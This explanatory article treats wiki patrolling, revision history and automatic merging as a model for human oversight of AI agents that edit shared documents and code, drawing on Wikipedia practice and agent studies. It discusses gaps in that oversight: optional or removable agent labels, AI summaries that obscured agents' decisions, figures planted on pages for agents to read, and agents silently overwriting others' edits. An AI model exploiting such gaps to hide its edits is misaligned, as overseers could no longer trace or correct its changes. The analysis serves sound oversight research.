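# Wiki patrolling and edit conflicts as a model for human oversight of AI edits

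## How wikis let people edit first and be checked afterwards

A wiki is a website that its readers can also write. They press an edit button, change the text and save. The best-known example is Wikipedia, which runs on MediaWiki, a free program that many companies, universities and hobby groups also use for their own wikis.

A wiki edit normally takes effect at once for every reader, and other people review it later. Most publishing puts review first. At a scientific journal, for example, editors and referees check a text before the journal prints it. Within two months of Wikipedia's start, its contributors had included the lack of prior review in their definition of a wiki. Wikipedia's March 2001 page *WikiWiki* describes software for writing web documents collectively "without the content being reviewed prior to its acceptance".

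Programs built on language models now edit shared documents and software code, as people do, and those responsible for these texts need some way to catch the bad changes. Wikis have long experience of letting strangers edit first and checking their changes afterwards, so they are a natural model to try.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose a reader of a Wikipedia article about a bridge thinks the opening year is wrong. She opens the page for editing, and MediaWiki sends her the current text. She changes 1932 to 1923, enters "fixed date" as the edit summary, and saves. If someone else has saved the page in the meantime, there is an edit conflict, and MediaWiki tries to combine the two versions by comparing each with the one both people started from.

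MediaWiki saves her text as a new revision and keeps the previous one. Each revision is a saved version of the page with its time, account and edit summary. Anyone can open the page's history and compare two revisions in a diff, which shows the lines that differ. In this case the diff shows one changed line.

The edit also appears in the recent-changes feed, a public list of all edits to the wiki, newest first. WiiBrew's *Help:Tracking changes*, a copy of MediaWiki's own help page, lists three other views of this activity, which show the history of a single page, newly created pages, and a single user's contributions. Patrollers often use the contributions view to get from one suspicious edit to everything else the account has done.

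Nobody can follow the whole feed on a busy wiki, so people with accounts keep watchlists, which show recent changes only to the pages they have chosen. Someone who cares about bridges will probably have this article on theirs. MediaWiki doesn't let anyone own a page, but according to MozillaWiki's *Help:Watching pages*, being able to watch and revert a page provides most of the benefits of ownership without giving one person absolute control.

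Other volunteers, called patrollers, read the feed itself, checking other people's recent edits and either reverting them or marking them as checked. SourceRuns' *Help:Patrolled edits* explains an optional MediaWiki function for sharing out this work. An unchecked edit carries a red exclamation mark in the feed. A patroller opens the diff, reads it and clicks a link to mark the edit as patrolled, so that colleagues know they can skip it. *Commons Patrol*, a guide for patrollers on Wikipedia's sister site for images, notes that the English Wikipedia, unusually, does not use the full function. Without the marks, two patrollers can check the same edit while another goes unread.

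A patroller can revert obvious vandalism by making an edit that restores an earlier version. The revert is also a revision, so it appears in the feed for others to check. The bridge edit is harder to judge because a changed year looks the same whether it is a correction, a slip or a joke. In August 2005, Wikipedia's recent changes patrol page warned that "sneaky" vandalism such as altered dates can be hard to spot, and it had a section where patrollers could post odd edits for somebody else to look at.

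The page described patrol as entirely voluntary, with no obligation attached, and the entries in that section give a fair idea of how this worked in practice. In July 2005 one patroller reported an account for replacing a link in the article on Edinburgh Airport. About five hours later, a second patroller had checked all four of the account's edits. Two, to the Glasgow page, were fair. Another had wiped the Edinburgh discussion page, and the second patroller had already undone it. On 1 August someone else reported that an unregistered visitor was blanking articles, but said they felt too lazy to revert it just then. Three days later the same person noted that it was apparently no longer an issue.

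If the account keeps going, patrollers leave increasingly stern messages on its discussion page. After the last message, they report the account to the administrators, who can block it. If nobody objects to the new date, it stays, and Wikipedia readers see 1923 as the year the bridge opened.

### Where the arrangement came from

The programmer Ward Cunningham put the first wiki, WikiWikiWeb, on the web in 1995. He explained in *Correspondence on the Etymology of Wiki* (2003) that "wiki wiki", which means "very quick", was the first Hawaiian term he learned, when an airline agent sent him to the airport shuttle bus of that name.

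The recent-changes list is older than the web wiki. In the early 1990s Cunningham worked at the electronics company Tektronix, where he built a collection of linked cards about the firm's engineering projects. He used HyperCard, an Apple program that ran on a single computer. In an interview with McAlearney, *Ward Cunningham on Wikis, Patterns, Mashups and More* (2006), he said he carried two ideas over to the wiki, "recent changes" and links to pages that nobody has written yet. He expected the site to reach perhaps a thousand pages and last a year, but eleven years later it had 30,000 pages.

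Cunningham seems to have valued the RecentChanges list mainly as a way for people to find each other. In gihyo.jp's *Ward Cunningham*, an interview for a Japanese technology publisher, he said it shows what others are working on at that moment and so draws many people to the same few pages. In The Quarto's *Ward Cunningham*, published in Wikimedia's newsletter in 2004, he credited the list with providing the wiki's community, because visitors who can see editors at work are encouraged to become editors. The people who followed the list also guarded the site. When a newcomer to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities modeled on Cunningham's, asked why vandals had not wrecked the whole site, another contributor credited RecentChanges and the "RecentChangesJunkies" who read it.

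The software enforced very little. Contributors needed no account and didn't have to give a name, according to Mental Floss. In *Exploring with Wiki* (2003), Cunningham told Venners that conventions about proper use existed only in the minds of the users, and that this works well "if you have a trusting community". Activity was also slow by later standards. People browsed by the day or the week, so someone who came back to a page after fifteen minutes would find little new.

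The first wiki began without a usable version history. Cunningham told The Quarto that he deliberately kept no record, so that deletions would be permanent and people would think before making them. But Helmut Leitner wrote on MeatballWiki in 2002 that he had once hoped the lack of a safety net would draw the community together to protect its pages. In his experience, most users did not know that protecting them was their job, and damage stayed. Cunningham's wiki later got a form of version history.

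Wikipedia relied on saved versions from the beginning. Its *DisRuption*, another page from March 2001, answers the worry about "spammers, idiots, nuts" by saying that anyone who knows how can quickly restore a ruined page, and that would-be vandals know this and so have little incentive to try. This deterrent works on people who want their damage to last, or who get bored, but it is weaker against somebody who gains from each minute the damage stays up. MeatballWiki's *MotivationEnergyAndCommunity* makes that distinction for spam, saying that a teenage vandal loses interest while a spammer has a stable profit motive.

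MeatballWiki also gave the general approach its name, soft security. Hard security controls access, with passwords, permissions and locks. Soft security leaves the door open and arranges things so that damage is easy to repair and friendly behaviour is the easy course. Its contributors worked out a long catalogue of devices, several of which matter for what follows:

- An audit trail tells people who did what, and when. It does not necessarily let them undo it.
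- Reversible change means that no damage need be permanent. People can reverse a change without knowing who made it.
- Peer review relies on other members to keep anyone from damaging the system.
- Limiting damage means keeping the mistakes that nobody can prevent within tolerable bounds.
- Delaying action is for changes that nobody can reverse. These should wait until peers have had a chance to look.

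Soft security is a collective defence. It loses its force when only one person does the defending, partly because the offender has no reason to think that person speaks for anyone else. A reader named Sean Kleinjung objected on the same page that a handful of bad actors may be enough to destroy the thing worth protecting, and that in many situations good behaviour from 99% of people "is NOT good enough".

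Open editing survived abuse on one early wiki but eventually failed on another. Within an hour of the technology news site Slashdot running a story about FlexWiki, a wiki with ties to Microsoft, visitors began posting advertisements and insults on its pages. The wiki's maintainers withstood them, and Microsoft's *The WikiWay* gives part of the credit to the Recent Changes page, which lets anyone monitor what is happening. Those visitors were people with a passing grudge, but Cunningham's own site had more trouble with programs. In 2005, after what he described as continued abuse by vandals and computer programs, he began to require a code word for saving a page, and he displayed the word only when he could supervise the site himself. Contributors on the other side of the world complained on MeatballWiki that they could hardly ever edit. By 2014 a prolonged attack by bots had made open editing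 unworkable, Mental Floss reports, and the site, which was the first wiki, is now read-only.

### What an AI agent does when it edits

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools that can change files, pages or other systems. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task.

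Suppose the operator asks an agent to update an installation guide. A program around the model gives it this instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a request, such as one to open a file. The program carries out the request and returns the file's contents as text, and the model writes its next request. This loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it. One task can involve dozens of steps and change many files, and the operator doesn't have to watch any of them.

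If the guide is a wiki page, the agent fetches the current text, writes a new version and submits it through MediaWiki's API. MediaWiki saves it as an ordinary revision under whichever account the operator supplied.

A codebase, the files that make up a piece of software, works a little differently. Programmers usually keep it in a version-control system such as Git, which records changes as commits. A commit is a saved set of changes to one or more files, with a time, an author's name and a short message. An agent often makes its commits on a separate copy of the code, runs the project's automated tests, and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for review before it joins the main codebase.

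Most parts of the wiki have a counterpart here.

| On a wiki | In a codebase | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Commit | Find out what changed, when and under which name |
| Edit summary | Commit message | Learn the stated reason for a change |
| Diff | Code diff | Read only the lines that differ |
| Recent-changes feed | Pull-request queue | Find the changes that need a look |
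| Patroller | Code reviewer | Judge the change |
| Revert | Reverting commit | Put the earlier version back |

Cunningham also helped pioneer agile programming, a way of building software in small, frequent steps, and he told gihyo.jp that wikis and agile programming were two sides of the same coin. He said programmers should have automated tests so that the computer exposes a mistake while the last change is still easy to undo.

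The feed of wiki changes and the queue of pull requests are the loosest match, because readers can already see the changes in the feed, while a pull request normally waits for approval. The wiki model fits most closely where agents save directly to a live document or commit directly to the main codebase, and people check the changes afterwards.

### The case for the model

Nothing in the wiki arrangement requires editors to be competent or well-meaning. It requires only that other people can find and repair what they get wrong. This is what makes it attractive for AI agents, whose reliability is hard to establish in advance. Put as an argument, the case has seven premises:

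1. The system records every change, and undoing one is cheap.
2. The system detects changes that clash with each other.
3. An account identifies one author, so one bad edit tells patrollers something about the account's other edits.
4. Patrollers who look at a bad edit can notice that it is bad.
5. Patrollers can check edits as fast as the edits arrive.
6. The harm that a bad edit does before someone corrects it is tolerable.
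7. Someone can correct the author, or stop it.

If all seven are true, people can let AI agents change shared documents and codebases immediately and rely on a public history, a feed and patrollers to catch problems.

Some of the premises sound alike, but one can hold while another fails. A wiki may make every edit easy to undo (premise 1) and still fail premise 6, because correcting the dose in a medical article doesn't help a reader who took the wrong dose an hour earlier. Premises 4 and 5 are separate because patrollers may be able to recognise a bad edit but never open it.

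The argument depends on premise 3 more than its place in the list suggests. The patroller who went through the four airport edits assumed that one person had made them all. Patrollers who skip a trusted account's edits to save time for other edits make the same assumption, as does anyone who leaves a warning on an account's discussion page and expects the author of the next edit to have read it.

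## Revision history and undoing changes

The case for the model starts from the premise that the system records every change and that changes are easy to undo. This is nearly true of a wiki page's text, but less true of what people have done with the text before an edit is undone. The record also lacks much of what a patroller would want to know about an AI agent's edit.

According to MediaWiki's code documentation, each revision holds its text, time, account, edit summary and size, a mark for minor edits, and the number of the revision it replaced. It also has a hash, a short code that the software computes from the content. Identical texts have identical hashes, so researchers can find reverts by looking for repeated hashes in a page's history.

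Administrators can hide a revision's text, edit summary or account name from the public, for example when an edit contains someone's home address. MediaWiki keeps the hidden parts, and people with the right permission can still read them.

### Three ways to revert

Suppose the bridge opened in 1932, and the reader who changed the year to 1923 was wrong. Before a patroller finds the mistake, a second editor adds a paragraph about traffic to the end of the article, and a third rewrites the opening sentence to read "opened in 1923 after four years of work".

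He can open the version from before the wrong date and save it again. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* explains that MediaWiki first shows a warning that saving will remove every later change. This method works no matter what edits came later, but the article loses the traffic paragraph and the new opening sentence unless he pastes them back.

The undo link is for reversing one edit in the middle of a page's history. According to MediaWiki's *Manual:Reverts*, the software takes the diff between the bad revision and the one before it, reverses it, and applies the result to the current text. Here the reversed diff replaces the line containing 1923 with the line containing 1932. If the traffic paragraph were the only later edit, the undo would succeed and produce a text that had never existed before, with the right year and the new paragraph.

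But the third editor has rewritten the line that undo needs to replace. MediaWiki can't apply the reversed diff, so it opens an ordinary edit form, where the patroller has to correct the year by hand. Undo can also fail when the edits are close together but don't overlap, because it uses the same kind of merging that MediaWiki uses for edit conflicts.

Rollback undoes all the consecutive edits made by the last account to edit a page. If one account has made the last six edits, a single click restores the most recent revision by anyone else, with an automatic summary and no preview. Rollback identifies authors by account name, so its accuracy depends on how well accounts match authors. Wikipedia's rollback guideline allows it for obvious vandalism, and for widespread unhelpful edits by a malfunctioning bot if the patroller gives an explanation in an appropriate place.

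On the bridge article, rollback would remove the third editor's good rewrite, because it is the newest edit, and leave the wrong year. Rollback also fails if someone else saves the page before the patroller clicks, or if the page has only ever had one author. If an AI agent created an article and nobody else has edited it, there is no other author's version to restore, so an administrator has to delete the article instead.

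Undoing a change is easiest just after someone has made it and gets harder as others edit around it. The hardest case is a history in which good and bad edits alternate. Wikipedia's help page on reverting advises people to examine every edit in the affected stretch, undo what they can starting with the newest, and then copy passages from several old versions by hand, which can take hours. An agent that returns to a busy page twenty times while people are also working on it would routinely produce such a history.

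Reverting a commit in Git is similar to undoing a wiki edit. Git creates a new commit that reverses the old one, leaves later commits in place, and stops with a conflict if they changed the same lines. But a commit can cover many files, while a wiki revision covers only one page. If an agent renames a product across forty wiki pages, somebody has to undo forty revisions to reverse the change. In Git, the agent can make the same change in one commit, which can be undone with one revert if it contains no unrelated changes.

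Git's record is easier to damage, though. Someone with enough permission can rewrite the history and overwrite the shared copy with it, so many projects block this on their main branch. Git also stores only what someone commits. One programmer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, found it annoying when an AI tool mixed new code into their uncommitted work, because the two were hard to separate later. Git can't restore the work as it was just before the AI's edits, because that version was never committed.

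### What a revert cannot reach

Revision history guarantees that people can restore the text after a change. Calling a change reversible can also mean that they can repair later work built on it or undo its effects outside the text, which revision history does not guarantee.

Suppose a company keeps its price list in a shared document, and an agent asked to tidy the formatting changes the price of a pump from £1,900 to £1,090. The next day, a salesperson copies the new price into a contract, which the customer signs. Someone in finance uses the list to forecast the quarter's revenue. Two days later, a third colleague spots the error and clicks undo. This corrects the price list within seconds, and the list's history shows which account made the change and when.

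The forecast is still wrong. Its author could fix it in a few minutes but has to hear about the mistake first, and because the history of the price list doesn't record who has read it or copied from it, somebody has to ask around. The contract is harder to fix because the company can't change it alone once it is signed, even if everyone there knows the price is wrong. Unless the customer consents to a change or the company has some legal ground for getting out of the deal, it sells the pump for £810 less than it meant to.

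In a cascading rollback, one failed database transaction forces the database to undo every other transaction that relied on its results. Practical databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it is complete. On a wiki, however, people can build on a change before anyone has checked it. When several agents work on the same code, they may also build on each other's bad changes. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, lists keeping shared state consistent across multiple agents among the open problems.

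As with the signed contract, reverting a software change does not necessarily undo its effects. If an agent commits a faulty change to an online shop's checkout program and the company deploys it, reverting the commit repairs only the source code. The shop's servers keep running the faulty release until somebody deploys a corrected one, and customers who have already bought something have paid the wrong amount.

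Database changes can be harder to undo. If the same commit came with a script that deleted all the customers' phone numbers, reverting it would remove the script but not bring back the numbers. They would exist only in a backup, if there is one, and simply restoring last night's backup would erase today's orders. MeatballWiki's contributors recommended delay for this kind of change.

### What the history leaves out

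When a person changes a price without explanation, a colleague can ask why. An agent's edit comes from a session, which is the running text of its instructions, its tool requests and their results, including any pages it read. A MediaWiki revision has no field for this text. The closest is the edit summary, which the agent usually writes itself.

A patroller looking at the pump's new price therefore can't tell whether the operator asked for a discount, the agent misread a supplier's web page, or someone planted the figure on a page for agents to find. The cause matters because, if the figure was planted, somebody should check everything else the agent took from that page. If the operator hasn't kept a record of the session, there may be no way to find out. A new session with the same model can produce a plausible explanation, but it has no memory of making the edit.

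Programmers have begun to record that an agent was involved. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual labels. Most often, the agent adds a line at the end of the commit message naming itself as co-author, and the person who runs it is the main author. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Some agents add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". None of these labels shows how much the person checked or rewrote before the commit.

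The labels are also optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users replace its label with any text, and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets users turn its label off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, the default setting for naming the Copilot agent as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. The number of labelled commits may therefore change only because settings changed.

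One project shows how much the labels can miss. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the translation of a mathematical proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Language models wrote all the code and made all 2,778 commits. Agents made only 464 of these under their own accounts, and another 324 named an agent as co-author. Anyone relying on the labels would have credited the other 1,990 commits, almost 72%, to people. This is partly because agents running on team members' machines at first used those people's accounts. The true share is rarely known, as it is here, and other projects may label more consistently.

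Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits from their content. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, the stores in which projects keep their code and its history, and removed the labels. Given one agent's commit and one other commit, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But only about 6% of the commits in the test came from labelled agents, so even a good ranking produced many false alarms, and at best one flagged commit in three was an agent's.

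The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and much less on the code itself. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words and the median human message had 10. An operator could presumably remove this difference by asking for short messages. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because the study counted a commit as human when it found no sign of an agent or other bot. Horikawa and colleagues say that detection can help reviewers decide what to look at first but can't replace a record made at the time.

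A better record might have settled a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed the request, which changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, saying that it was probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits had no label for AI use, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

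A label doesn't show why an agent made a change, so some projects also store a log of the agent's session. These logs are scarce. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions from 205 repositories, and found a median of eight sessions per repository. AIDev, a much larger collection with 932,791 pull requests by agents, has no session transcripts.

Logs are also long, but having a model summarise them can lose important information. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) links readable session logs to the task that each change was meant to complete. It reports that the AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured" the agent's actual decisions, and suggests giving agents standing instructions to preserve the important ones. It also treats the person directing the agent as the author of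 the contribution, however much of the code the agent produced. This keeps somebody answerable for the change, but the author's name alone no longer shows who or what wrote it.

Reviewers might not use fuller records. The programmers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* disagreed about whether seeing the AI conversation would affect how they reviewed code. They agreed more about their own work, where they wanted to know which parts an AI had written so they could check them. One also wanted to see the prompts.

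### When bots revert bots

Agents can revert changes as easily as they make them. Wikipedia has many years of experience with simpler programs that do both. These bots handle chores such as repairing links, and each normally runs under its own account and has a human owner.

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often Wikipedia bots undo each other's work. They examined roughly the first ten years of edits from 13 language editions, identified 1,549 bots, and counted a revert whenever a page returned to an earlier version. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. The researchers concluded that bots built to collaborate "may end up in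 continuous disagreement".

The gap between 105 and three is mostly due to how much bots edit, as Tsvetkova and colleagues point out. By their figures, about 0.2% of bot edits on the English Wikipedia were reverts of other bots, compared with about 7.9% of human edits that were reverts of other people. They found that most of the disagreement involved bots maintaining the links between language editions. They believed this disagreement had ended after 2013, when many editions began to take these links from a shared database, Wikidata.

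In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), researchers who had each contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, objected to counting reverts as conflicts. They built a new dataset from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, with 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, 561,936 of them in articles. In 93.9% of the article cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article. The median revert came 62 days after the edit, which is slow for a conflict between bots.

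These figures seem to contradict the earlier study because the two studies counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of editors across the whole encyclopedia. Among pairs of English Wikipedia bots in which one had reverted the other, they found reverts in both directions in 46%, against 9% of human pairs. Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two bots that tidy thousands of pages will sooner or later undo each other's edits somewhere, even if they never revert each other on the same page.

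An example from 2009 shows how a revert can be cooperative. An editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, putting spaces around the dash in the title. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old title so that it forwarded readers to the new name. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the old title to match. Its edit restored the page to the version before Xqbot's, so it counts as a revert. Both bots were running the same code and did their job correctly, and any disagreement was between the editors who renamed the article. Repairs to forwarding pages and language links made up 95.8% of the bot-on-bot reverts in articles.

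Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts between bots. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two bots made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed, even though every edit was in the public history. Mathbot's owner fixed the problem after someone raised it on a discussion page.

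How common such conflicts are depends on what counts as one. Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by kind, using more than 60 patterns in the edit summaries, and checked random samples against the diffs. If every revert they could not explain as routine work counted as a conflict, conflicts would make up no more than 4% of the reverts in articles. Their best estimate is about 0.5%, which includes only unexplained reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and involved two bots reverting each other more than once on a page. This estimate would miss a bot that wrongly undid another bot's work once and was not reverted in turn, so it measures edit wars better than mistakes.

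Edit summaries can also be wrong. In July 2016 CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it remove part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II removed the text again, and the two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the Central African Republic. Throughout, CyberBot II's edit summary read "Rescuing 1 sources", a message its owner had written for the bot's intended task.

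An AI agent can write a new summary for each edit. These summaries may be more informative than a fixed message, but they are harder to sort with 60 patterns. People overseeing several agents would have to compare the summaries with the diffs to tell whether a series of reverts was routine maintenance or two agents undoing each other's work.

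## Edit conflicts and automatic merging

The second premise is that the system detects conflicting changes. MediaWiki and Git detect when two people have changed the same lines, but they usually merge changes to different lines without a warning, even when those changes contradict each other.

### When two people save the same page

Suppose Ana and Ben both open the article about the bridge at noon. MediaWiki sends each of them the current text and its revision number. Ana saves at 12:05. When Ben saves at 12:10, his browser sends the noon revision number back with his text, and MediaWiki finds that the page now has a newer revision.

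MediaWiki responds to this edit conflict in two stages, according to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, where its developers track bugs and plans. It first tries a three-way merge, comparing Ana's and Ben's texts with the noon version that both started from. If the merge works, MediaWiki saves the combined text as Ben's revision, and Ben sees no sign of the conflict. If it fails, Ben has to resolve the conflict himself. MediaWiki skips both stages if the newer revision came from Ben's own account, which matters when several agents share an account.

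MozillaWiki's *Help:Edit conflict*, a copy of an older MediaWiki help page, describes the screen that Ben gets when the merge fails. The screen shows Ana's version at the top, his own at the bottom and a diff in between. He can work his changes into her version, or hers into his. The page suggests mentioning the conflict in the edit summary so that Ana can check how he combined the two versions. If both have written a long section on the same subject, it advises Ben to save his and then decide with Ana which is better.

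An agent that saves through the API gets an error message instead of this screen. The agent might then merge the two texts carefully or just resubmit its own, depending on its instructions and how well the model follows them.

MediaWiki shows the conflict screen if even one of Ben's changes clashes with another edit, even if it could have merged all the others. When a merge succeeds, it doesn't tell the user. In *Automatical merge of conflicting non-section edits to unintersecting sets of sections*, a request to the developers, a user called matt asked for a notice telling people that the software had combined their work with someone else's, so that they could check the result. The replies confirm that MediaWiki merges silently.

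Some pages also have separately stored parts, such as a text and a set of data fields. According to the Phabricator ticket, MediaWiki may silently overwrite someone's changes to the extra parts if the merge ignores them.

### How diff3 combines two versions

For the merge itself, MediaWiki hands the whole page to diff3, a program that Randy Smith created in 1988. Git uses the same method. Suppose two agents start from this six-line plan for a grant application:

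1. Lead: Priya
2. Budget: £40,000
3. Partners: two
4. Letters: one from each partner
5. Format: PDF
6. Send to: city council

Agent A adds the line "Deputy: Tom" after line 1, and Agent B changes line 5 to "Format: Word". To combine these edits, diff3 matches lines by their content. It can't go by line number, because A's new line pushes the format line down to line 6, so replacing line 5 would overwrite the line about letters.

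It first makes two diffs, one between the original and A's version and one between the original and B's. A's diff has one added line. B's diff has one changed line. Next, diff3 looks for original lines that both diffs leave alone, which here are lines 1 to 4 and line 6. These lines hold the three versions in alignment and divide the text into chunks. The program then goes through the chunks from top to bottom:

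| Original | Agent A | Agent B | Merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead: Priya | Same | Same | Lead: Priya |
| Nothing | Deputy: Tom | Nothing | Deputy: Tom |
| Budget, partners and letters | Same | Same | Budget, partners and letters |
| Format: PDF | Same | Format: Word | Format: Word |
| Send to: city council | Same | Same | Send to: city council |

If all three versions of a chunk match, diff3 copies it. If only one agent's version differs from the original, diff3 uses that version. The merged plan has seven lines and includes both changes.

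Now suppose both agents change line 5 of the original plan, A to "Format: Word" and B to "Format: paper copy". This is a textual clash: both versions of the chunk differ from the original and from each other, so diff3 has no basis for choosing between them. Git writes both versions into the file between marker lines, and someone has to pick one. MediaWiki stops the merge and shows the conflict screen.

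The method also reports some false conflicts. If A changes line 4 and B changes line 5, no unchanged line separates the edits, so diff3 treats the two lines as one chunk that both agents changed and reports a conflict. This is why MediaWiki's undo can fail on edits that are merely close together. False conflicts happen easily on wikis because a paragraph is usually a single long line, so corrections to different sentences in it can conflict.

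Moving lines can cause errors that conflict markers don't show. In *Merging with diff3*, a programming tutorial, Alice and Bob edit the ingredients of a fish soup. Alice moves the garlic and onions below the tomatoes, while Bob moves the salmon up to second place. diff3 marks a conflict above the tomatoes, where both have changed the order. Only Alice's version has changed below the tomatoes, so diff3 accepts her garlic and onions there without marking a conflict. Someone who resolves the marked conflict by keeping Bob's lines will list garlic and onions twice.

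### Merges that succeed and are wrong

Suppose the first paragraph of a plan gives the application deadline as 1 May. One agent learns that the funder has extended the deadline and changes the date to 15 May. Another agent, which opened the plan before that change, adds a sentence to paragraph 4 that gives the due date for drafts as 10 April, three weeks before the application deadline.

Nobody has changed paragraphs 2 and 3, so diff3 finds two separate chunks with one change in each, and the merge succeeds. The plan now has a deadline of 15 May and a draft date that is supposed to be three weeks earlier but is five weeks earlier. It should be 24 April. This is a semantic clash, in which two changes merge without a warning but contradict or break each other.

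A patroller who reads the two diffs will probably miss the inconsistency. The first shows a new deadline, which is correct. The second shows a new sentence in paragraph 4, which was correct for the version the agent had read. The deadline is too far up the page to appear in the second diff, so the patroller would have to open the whole plan and count the weeks.

The same thing happens in code. Suppose one agent renames a function from `get_price` to `fetch_price` and updates every call to it, while another agent writes a new invoice page that calls `get_price`. Git merges the changes because they are in different files, but the invoice page now calls a function that no longer exists. In some programming languages, a compiler reports this before the program can run. In Python, the error normally appears only when somebody opens an invoice.

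Other semantic clashes produce no error. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds up lookups by adding a cache, which stores recently used prices, and changes the existing update function so that it clears each price it updates from the cache. Another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once but doesn't clear them from the cache. After the merge, someone uses the new function to lower a cached price from 100 to 80, and the program still returns 100.

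### Changes that never reach the merge

In all these examples, the software detected that two people had been working at the same time. It can miss what MozillaWiki's help page calls logical edit conflicts. For example, someone copies a page into a text editor, reorganises it for an hour, and pastes the whole thing back as a single edit. If he opens a fresh edit form to paste it, MediaWiki receives the newest revision number and doesn't try to merge. His edit then overwrites any small corrections that other people made during the hour.

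Agents can easily overwrite other people's edits, because they typically submit a complete new text. The program that runs the model can tell MediaWiki's API which revision the agent started from, but the API doesn't require this. If the program leaves it out, or looks up the newest revision just before saving and gives that instead, the agent's text replaces whatever others have written in the meantime.

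It also matters whether the model or the surrounding program supplies the version number. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 proposed database changes from three small language models and replayed them while something else changed the data. In one setup, the model supplied the number of the version it had read. This let unsafe changes through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, which happened to match the new version. Phi-4-mini got the number wrong in 43.7% of its proposals. When the surrounding program recorded the version instead, no unsafe changes got through.

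According to the help page, a revert can also wipe out an edit that someone saved a moment earlier, because saving an old version of a page doesn't trigger conflict detection. The help page recommends looking at the diff after every revert.

MediaWiki checks for edit conflicts one page at a time. If the deadline is on the plan page and the draft date is on a calendar page, two agents can contradict each other without causing an edit conflict. Git handles a pull request with many files as one change, but it compares lines of text, so it can't detect that one file depends on a line in another.

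### How often coding agents clash

Researchers have measured textual clashes on a large scale because Git alone can find them. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge 107,026 unmerged pull requests by AI agents, drawn from the AIDev collection, into their target branches. Git reported a textual clash in 27.67% of cases. The rate was about 10% for the smallest requests, which typically changed two lines, and nearly 30% for those that changed about 25. It also varied by agent, from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex.

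The 28% rate covers only agents' unmerged pull requests. The study left out merged requests because Git doesn't record clashes that somebody fixed along the way, and many of those requests presumably merged without trouble. Old requests that are still open also have more time to fall behind the rest of the code. The study had no matching sample of requests by people. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but it counted merges rather than unmerged requests, so the two rates don't show whether agents clash more than people do.

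Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tested agents' pull requests against each other, which is closer to what happens on a busy wiki. In their sample of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request. They selected 747 overlapping pairs and could replay 716. The requests clashed in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two sessions of Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products.

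About 42% of these clashes were over whole files. Either one agent had deleted a file the other had changed, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from much older models than today's.

The gap between same-product and mixed pairs may be smaller than it looks. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) looked only at the 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair. The clash rates there were 28.3% for same-product pairs and 43.3% for mixed pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). They no longer claim that mixing products makes clashes more likely. Mixed pairs were only 0.5% of the overlapping pairs.

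The follow-up also found that 79 of the 167 clashing pairs (47.3%) had no changed file in common. These textual clashes can happen because a pull request lists only the changes made since its own starting point, while Git compares two branches with the last version they share, which may be older. One branch can therefore contain other people's changes to a file that the second agent edited. Giving each agent its own files would not have prevented these clashes. Trying the merge is a better test than comparing file lists, and it took a median of 0.02 seconds.

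All three studies count only textual clashes, so they understate how often agents' changes are incompatible. Their counts also miss cases where agents do the same job twice in different files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no changed file in common.

Finding semantic clashes requires running the merged code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) set 652 tasks in which two agents each added a feature to the same codebase. The features were compatible but involved overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The researchers then merged the two results and ran the tests for both features. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent that built both features.

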